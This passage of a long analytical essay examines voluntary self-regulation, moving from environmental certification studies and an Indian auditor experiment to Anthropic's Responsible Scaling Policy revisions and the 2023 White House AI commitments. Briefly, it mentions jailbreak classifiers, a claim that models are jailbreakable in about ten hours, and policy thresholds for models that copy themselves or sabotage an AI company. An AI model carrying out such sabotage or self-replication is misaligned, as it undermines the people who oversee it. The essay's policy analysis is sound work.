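Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined whether certified facilities obeyed the law better. Of the 3,709 American facilities in their sample, 151 held the certificate by the end of 2001. They estimated that certification cut the time a facility spent in breach of air pollution rules by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. But the averages they report differ by only about four days a year, with certified facilities in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Most of the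 estimated benefit therefore seems to come from their statistical correction for which facilities chose to join. The correction is reasonable in principle, since facilities with a middling record were the most likely to seek the certificate, but it makes the 25-day estimate less certain than a direct count.

A second study, *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), covered over 3,000 facilities and found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others. A Swedish study, *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance*, compared over 12 years 66 manufacturers that had an environmental management system with 50 that didn't. Their rates of improvement did not differ significantly in any of six areas, but with so few companies, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

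Aravind and Christmann (2011) offered an explanation for such mixed results by separating facilities that practise the standard from those that merely hold the certificate. Overall, certified facilities performed no better than uncertified ones. Those that had implemented the standard well performed better, but low-level implementers did not. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes low-level implementers as firms that had not put much time or money into maintaining and updating their systems.

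Suppose half of all certified plants follow the standard and cut their emissions by 10%, while the other half get the certificate and change nothing. One study might detect the average cut of 5%, while another, with a smaller sample or more diligent uncertified plants, might not. A buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell which kind of certified plant they are buying from. Comparing the two kinds also does not prove that the standard caused the lower emissions, because a well-run plant is likely both to implement a standard properly and to pollute less.

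How closely a company follows a standard depends partly on outside scrutiny. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified companies in China based how fully they complied on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. The effect of certification may also depend on the type of harm. Across 138 countries, *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* linked a 1% rise in ISO 14001 adoption to a fall of about 0.064% in emissions of sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant. It found no comparable link for water pollution, which regulators and campaigners notice less.

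### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay the auditors who certify them. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, but a company could also hire a strict one to impress its customers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested what happens in practice through a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required certain industrial plants to hire their own private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator.

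The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the existing system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
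- In the second year, they also paid auditors according to how accurate their readings proved to be.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit, which suggests that auditors were writing down whatever number would pass. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not.

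Plants under the new system reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Because the plants were assigned at random, differences between companies that choose to join a scheme and those that don't cannot explain the result. The experiment cannot show which of the changes to the system mattered most.

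Outside auditors seem to have made no difference to American chemical plants under Responsible Care, whereas changing auditors' incentives in Gujarat reduced pollution. The Gujarat auditors measured chimney emissions and compared them with a legal limit, and the regulator who received their reports could punish the plant.

### Labels on AI products

A company can profit from a certificate that customers trust, even if the auditor did a poor job. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) used 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people to study how a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit would affect people's trust in it. The label raised trust and willingness to use the system, and the effect was stronger when the decision at stake was more serious.

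The interviews showed that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but did less for worries about how well the system performs. That distinction is sensible, since some certificates reveal little about performance. The survey recorded what people said about hypothetical uses, and they may pay less attention to a label when they actually choose a product. Still, if a label earns the most trust where mistakes are most serious, a careless developer of medical software has a strong reason to want one, which creates the same danger of adverse selection as in the chemical industry.

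### How much carries over to AI

Nuclear power is the usual example of successful self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox cite research crediting it with reducing the risk of accidents. They also note that federal enforcement backed the institute, which twice gave its assessments to the regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King likewise concludes that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on outside pressure or the threat of regulation.

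Like nuclear power, AI has few leading companies, which makes each one easier to watch. But an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival. Nuclear operators did not face this risk when they shut down a plant for repairs, because regulation limited competition between them.

The accident findings offer some hope, since a code can help when it directs managers' attention to harms that would be expensive for their own company, such as a chatbot leaking a client's files. But if someone used a model to start an epidemic, most of the loss would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer, and the damage could exceed what the company could pay. The company's own incentives to prevent such harm would be too weak, as they were with unregulated chemicals.

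When harms are rare, it is also hard to learn whether a certificate works. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 304 accidents to study, in records covering 23,780 plant-years. Suppose ten AI developers each face a 2% yearly risk of causing a disaster, and a certificate would cut that to 1%. Over ten years, we would expect two disasters without the certificate and one with it. Researchers could not distinguish that difference from luck, even though halving the risk would be a great achievement.

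For AI, an auditor would have to check something that happens more often than disasters, such as how a model responds to dangerous requests. An outside team could apply the Gujarat method by rerunning a random sample of a developer's safety tests on the released model and comparing the results with the published ones. This would catch false reporting, but a developer could still choose tests that miss the real danger. There is also no agreed limit for AI like the one for smoke.

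It also matters who appoints that team. Anthropic hired the firm that certified it, and the White House accord of September 2026 also lets AI companies choose their own auditors. Large certification firms have more to lose from a scandal than a small auditor in Gujarat, and accreditation bodies check some of their work. Still, assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would remove much of the temptation to go easy on clients, and would cost little to arrange because there are so few leading developers.

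## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

ISO 42001 lets each company set its own limits on risk. Anthropic had already set limits for the most serious risks in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a safety framework it published in September 2023, sixteen months before it announced its certificate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones. Many readers took the policy as a promise to stop training or releasing models whenever their dangers exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026, and people still disagree about whether it had ever really made one.

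### The first version

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model knew enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what safeguards models several generations away would need.

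Such a rule implies a pause whenever the safeguards are late. If a model crossed the ASL-3 threshold in June and the safeguards would not be ready until September, Anthropic would have to hold the model back for three months, whatever its competitors released in the meantime. Anthropic promised as much in version 1.0, committing to "pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back new ones, if its safety procedures fell behind. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The exception for competitors' behaviour was narrow. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

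Anthropic hoped the policy would work in several ways. Staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model and so build them faster, which the company called an "internal forcing function". Other developers would copy the policy and compete on safety, in a "race to the top". Evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would help persuade competitors and governments that the danger was real. Some later safeguards would be too hard for any company to build alone, and Anthropic hoped governments would be ready to help by then.

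The promise to pause also made the policy a potentially strong signal. In CSET's scheme, it is an example of tying hands, because Anthropic would face consequences only if it broke its word. A careless company would hesitate to make such a promise only if it expected to be held to it.

### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced several fixed rules with more flexible ones, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under version 2.0 it no longer had to run tests fixed in advance, but had to make the case that a model was still far enough from a threshold. If a model became able to copy itself and keep running without human help, the new version called for more testing and faster preparation, whereas version 1.0 would have automatically required stronger safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed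 up AI research.

Version 2.0 also widened the exception for competitors, which had previously required the other developer to be a bad actor on the way to causing a catastrophe. Williams and Freund report that it now applied if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

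On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists ways it fell short of version 1.0 during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, so they may have understated what the model could do. In one field, the testers had not designed their tests to provide the required safety margin for further scaling. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for disclosing them, but it responded to the late tests and the missing margin by relaxing the rules it had missed, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and removing the fixed margin.

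In March 2025 Anthropic added thresholds that would require safeguards stronger than ASL-3, including one for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. But it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels, so the rule added needless complexity. Two months later it activated ASL-3, when the tests for ASL-4 would have been due under the dropped promise.

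On 14 May 2025, days before that activation, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, the change that looks worst from outside. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer covered, for instance, a skilled engineer who had access to the weights and decided to sell them.

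Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. That is plausible, although one thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic changed its requirements "somewhat when inconvenient", and this revision fits the complaint. When a company amends a standard days before having to meet it, outsiders have little reason to think the standard constrained the company, even if the amendment is sensible.

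*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. Some of his colleagues believed that even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which Anthropic would probably have met without some of its new security measures. Anthropic adopted the easier reading in version 2.2.

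### What ASL-3 required in practice

Even so, the policy changed what Anthropic did. To meet the ASL-3 standard for released models, its researchers developed separate AI filters called classifiers. These scan users' requests and the model's answers and block content related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also vetted users who needed exemptions, paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, and gathered intelligence on people who might misuse its models.

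Karnofsky says Anthropic would not have become so resistant to these jailbreaks without something very much like the RSP. The work involved departments that had other priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided who should get exemptions, and made sure partner companies offering Anthropic's models ran the same classifiers. Because the RSP was written company policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer had grounds to press all of these departments to do their part.

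These are real burdens, and Anthropic took them on before it had proof of danger. It activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that wanted only publicity could have used that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

It is less clear how much the effort improved safety. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that someone could still jailbreak basically any model with roughly ten hours of effort. Ten hours is a small part of the time it takes to build a biological weapon. Habryka admitted he had spent only about five hours on the question, so his estimate is weak evidence. But Karnofsky is also unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort.

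The security work had mixed results too. Anthropic put much of its effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems. If a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit is 1 gigabyte an hour, a thief would need about six weeks to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice. Karnofsky calls this a pretty good bet, but worries that focusing on the weights led Anthropic to neglect many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against other attacks.

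### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026, the same week as a dispute with the Pentagon. This version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Ability that calls for action | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
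| Significant help for expert teams to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make a similar argument that also covers well-resourced attackers, probably with security near level SL4 |
| Enough access and autonomy for a model to commit serious sabotage, for instance inside an AI company | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage |
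| Dramatic acceleration of research, above all AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test the models' behaviour and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed users, company insiders nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

SL4, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND, would protect a model's weights against theft by states. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy promised this kind of security for its more capable models. It now appears only among the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause and its duty to produce an "affirmative case" once its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. This document would have explained how Anthropic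 had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of dangers as well, without giving a reason.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Employees can still report breaches anonymously. About once a year, a third party still checks whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether the models are safe.

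Version 3.0 introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and promises to report on its progress, but they are "not hard commitments", and it does not have to stop anything if it misses one. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to provide much of the pressure that a requirement to stop would. Since the company chooses the goals and grades itself, a careless company could choose easy goals and meet them all.

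Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the combined risk from all of Anthropic's released models and any unreleased models used internally that add significant risk, whereas a system card describes one model at its release. The company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create the danger anyway, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors.

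The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete text and can publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential details. These rules are stricter than those for an ISO 42001 auditor, but they apply to far fewer cases.

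Finally, Anthropic kept a conditional promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also applies if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, but Anthropic has not yet matched them. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not a delay.

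This reverses the burden of proof. Suppose Anthropic builds a model that dramatically speeds up AI research, its safeguards are not ready, and it cannot tell whether its nearest competitor is two months behind or a year. Under version 2.0, it would have had to wait unless it could show that another developer was about to pass the threshold with weaker safeguards. Under version 3.0, it can go ahead because it lacks clear evidence of a long lead. This uncertainty is probably normal, since Karnofsky says it is very hard to know the state of competitors' safeguards, and often even of their models.

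### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic had hoped that governments would solve this collective action problem by imposing rules on every developer, but found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

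The thresholds also turned out to be much vaguer than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Karnofsky thinks that a company that paused while the evidence was this unclear would look alarmist and persuade nobody.

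His third argument is that the pause gave Anthropic a motive to deceive itself. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could stop the company's work, so Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. The calculation from the first section shows why the pressure is so strong. Suppose a declaration forces a pause that costs $10 billion, while wrongly denying a real danger would eventually cost the company $20 billion. A company guided by money alone would make the declaration only if it thought the danger was more than 50% likely to be real. If a declaration instead required $200 million of extra security and reporting, the company would make it at anything above 1%. But the extra security and reporting would also protect the public much less than a pause.

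ASL-4 made the problem pressing, because most people understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the standard in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it just as much. RAND describes its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". Staff who had worked urgently towards ASL-3 could find no similar path to ASL-4, and had to choose between projects that were unlikely to succeed and gradual improvements.

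### The critics' reply

Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable, but says this was obvious when Anthropic made its promises. By his account, employees dismissed warnings that no AI company could soon defend itself against state hackers, and told people that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't. Karnofsky says it seemed useful to agree first on what was desirable and "figure something out" later if regulation did not come. That is a reasonable way to draft a proposal, but it makes the promise a much weaker signal, because a company can gain trust from it for years before having to do the difficult part.

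In July 2024, two outside writers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher quotes them in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies. Hermle and Leicht argued that developers need investors and suppliers of computing power to pay for billion-dollar training runs, and that those backers will not tolerate commitments that threaten returns. They were right about the pause, though "easily" overstates it. Karnofsky spent about a year pushing for the change, and Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which cost it money but let it keep releasing models.

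Critics also worry about losing the warning that a pause would have given others. A pause would have been a costly signal that Anthropic believed the danger was serious, and Williams and Freund say it could have prompted governments or other companies to act. They doubt that acknowledging high risk in a Risk Report would have the same effect. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, fears that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

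Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about version 3.0, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it more closely. They think Anthropic could otherwise have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer Anthropic's choice to drop the promise openly and offer something else. They value the reports on internal models, which no other leading developer provides in a structured way, and they point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use. They also felt that less had been lost because they had already thought a pause unlikely.

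They still worry that other companies may copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and they say Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework". They suggest inexpensive promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals. Karnofsky expects competitors to feel pressure to match good reports, but concedes that nothing in the policy's text forces any company to write them.

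### Was the pause ever a commitment?

The argument against calling it one rests on two clauses. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and from October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was about to pass a threshold. Karnofsky adds that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that METR's original 2023 proposal for such policies recommended a similar exception.

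But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) begins by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the earlier policy had committed it to keeping risk at acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This is difficult to reconcile with the view that the promise had always depended on what competitors did.

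Employees described the commitment in even firmer terms. Habryka recalls Anthropic staff saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. When someone complained online that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger explained that he had meant the policy was clear about what the conditions were, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka replied that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the conditions whenever it likes.

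Habryka's standard is too strict, because almost any company can amend almost any policy. A better test is what a reasonable outsider could expect, and the wording gave outsiders reason to expect that Anthropic would pause unless a competitor's actions compelled it to continue. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the rule instead of invoking the exception for competitors, while acknowledging that the situation it feared, in which it stopped and less careful developers moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". So the pause was a commitment with an exception, and Anthropic withdrew it before it had to choose between pausing and using the exception.

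Williams and Freund say Anthropic also "failed to correct" the impression that the promise was binding, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for that impression. Drake Thomas, another employee, told critics that much of the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. Thomas called this poor judgement, and said the policy had played some role in recruiting people worried about safety.

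The dates make this harder to excuse. Thomas knew of internal discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it in February. Anthropic still published the "public commitment" sentence again that May. It could have added a sentence saying that the pause depended on what competitors did, although a company can't announce every draft and Anthropic's board approved the change only shortly before the release.

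There is less evidence about how much harm the impression did. One commenter said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that few people had given specifics. The damage to Anthropic seems to have been limited and mostly reputational. Nine months after dropping the promise, it completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

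### Since February 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require a pause. The current text, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic. A second April revision has more substance because it lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

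In July Anthropic reduced the number of employees who see the complete Risk Reports. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance were to receive them. Now at least 200 people must receive them, and the rest get a version with a few omissions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. The change weakens one internal check, since the company had argued that many employees could object if the public version was misleading.

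Anthropic also redefined the threshold for automated research twice. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with two alternatives. Either the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI's contribution had plausibly doubled the rate of progress from what it would otherwise have been. This wording could count as a doubling a case where AI tools only kept progress at last year's rate, if the rate would have halved without them. In July Anthropic ruled out all cases where overall progress was steady or slowing.

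Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, though a sceptic might have expected it to use the narrower definition to avoid ever doing so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that July's models had crossed an early warning threshold.

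Both sides of the dispute can cite this as evidence. The threshold derives from the one that Karnofsky feared would force a pause, and Anthropic reached it less than nine months after removing the pause commitment. This supports the view that Anthropic withdrew the promise just as it began to constrain the company. But Anthropic also declared the threshold met on uncertain evidence once doing so no longer required it to stop, which is what Karnofsky's argument about incentives predicts.

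Anthropic has met some of the Roadmap's goals. By April it had launched its planned security projects, an easy goal to meet since it only had to start them. A harder goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or beat all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete in October, almost three months early, based on the company's own comparison.

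On 30 November chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably it acts as humans intend). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is short, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. If investors reward such announcements, a careless company has a reason to make them too. Still, Anthropic's policy apparently left it free to continue, so its choice to delay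 is some evidence of responsible development, though a longer delay would be better evidence.

In the same essay, Amodei called a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but asked for laws "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such laws would impose on every developer a rule similar to the one Anthropic had dropped in February.

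## Joint pledges to governments in Washington and Seoul

Anthropic had made its Responsible Scaling Policy alone, so it could drop the promise to pause without outside agreement. A pledge that several rivals make together to a government should be harder to drop, because the rivals can watch one another and the government has some reputation at stake. The leading developers made two such pledges, one to the White House in July 2023 and one at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, but neither came with penalties or inspectors.

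### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. Test models for misuse and dangerous abilities, using both staff and outside experts who try to make them misbehave ("red-teaming").
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
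3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from the company's own employees.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish reports on each important new model, covering its abilities, limits and safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
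8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the voluntary commitments in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

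The administration had at first described the commitments more modestly, as a "bridge to government action". The companies said only that they "intend" the commitments to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly called them a valuable first step in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and said they had to lead to binding rules.

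The July text also had a large gap. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than the industry's current best, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose best model ranked fifth in the world could therefore release one that ranked second without red-teaming it or publishing a report on it, because a more powerful model was already on sale. In September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, which would include the one in this example. The revised wording still did not cover new models weaker than the company's best.

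### Scoring the signatories

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 signatories against the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each quoting part of the original text, and gave a company one point for each indicator it met. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

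One of the 30 indicators comes from the third commitment, in which companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might steal a model. To earn the point, a company had to show that it ran such a programme for its own models or AI services. The results were as follows:

- **Anthropic** got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy described an insider risk programme.
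- **OpenAI** got nothing, because the researchers found no evidence of one.
- **Nvidia** and **Salesforce** sell insider threat detection to their customers, but neither clearly stated that it protected its own AI in this way, so they got nothing either.
- **Palantir** got the point by default, because as far as the researchers knew it did not develop frontier models.

Nvidia sells such a service, so it would be surprising if it did nothing similar for itself. A zero can therefore mean either that a company did nothing or that it did not publish what it did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. Companies also have more reason to keep quiet about security than about any other subject, because a detailed account of their defences would help a thief.

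A point shows only that a programme exists, so Anthropic would not have lost this one by deciding in May 2025 to stop requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders.

On average the companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, or four points, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least fifteen months before. Because all the companies had signed, customers could not use that fact alone to tell high scorers from low scorers.

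Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 23% in their detailed results, and the difference comes from Palantir's default points. Ten other companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was only 34%, which is harder to excuse because outsiders need to know about a reward for it to attract reports.

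Some of the higher scores are also inflated. Companies averaged 92% on the watermark commitment, but those whose main models produce no sound or images got full marks for it. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way, and without that commitment its score would fall from 80% to 77%. Palantir's total is affected more, since seven of its 14 points in the detailed table are for kinds of model it does not make.

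The vaguest commitments were hard to score. Companies promised, for instance, to work on "protecting children". Meta got the point for working with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers were stricter about helping citizens understand AI, and no company got that point. OpenAI missed it despite launching a $2 million AI education fund with Microsoft, because the fund's description covered what AI can do but not its limitations or its effects on society. Other researchers could reasonably have decided both cases differently, so a gap of a few points between two companies means little, but the gap between 83% and 13% is too large to explain this way.

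The companies' own accounts cannot replace such a study. Meta claimed it met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing non-public information. Salesforce cited a programme that pays people who find security flaws, but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems.

### Did the pledge change anything?

A company that kept all eight commitments might have done the same without signing. The scores cannot show whether signing made a difference, partly because the researchers looked for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. OpenAI got a point for a bug bounty it had launched that April. Microsoft got one for an industry coalition on labelling AI content that it had helped to found in 2021.

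The scores also suggest that the companies differed before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, although the second group had only two months less to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. That is plausible, since the White House negotiated the text with those seven companies, and some of its terms made little sense for the later signatories. Some of the later signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

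Companies did take the easy steps. All 16 got the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they agreed to let the institute test new models before and after release. In Spence's terms, joining the consortium was a signal that a careless company could send as easily as a careful one. Giving government testers access to an unreleased model is riskier for a careless company, because the testers may find a problem.

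The pledges' most likely real effect is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers exchange information about risks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the same month they promised to "establish or join" such a forum. They may have planned it anyway, but the timing suggests that the negotiations at least sped it up. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six members had the six highest scores in the study, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other companies, though part of that lead comes from points awarded for membership.

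A stronger test would compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, before and after July 2023, as researchers did for the chemical industry's code. This is almost impossible for AI because nearly every leading American developer at the time signed. Wang and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, which is for each company to report six months after signing what it has done about each commitment. A good report would also list what the company was already doing when it signed.

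### A deleted web page

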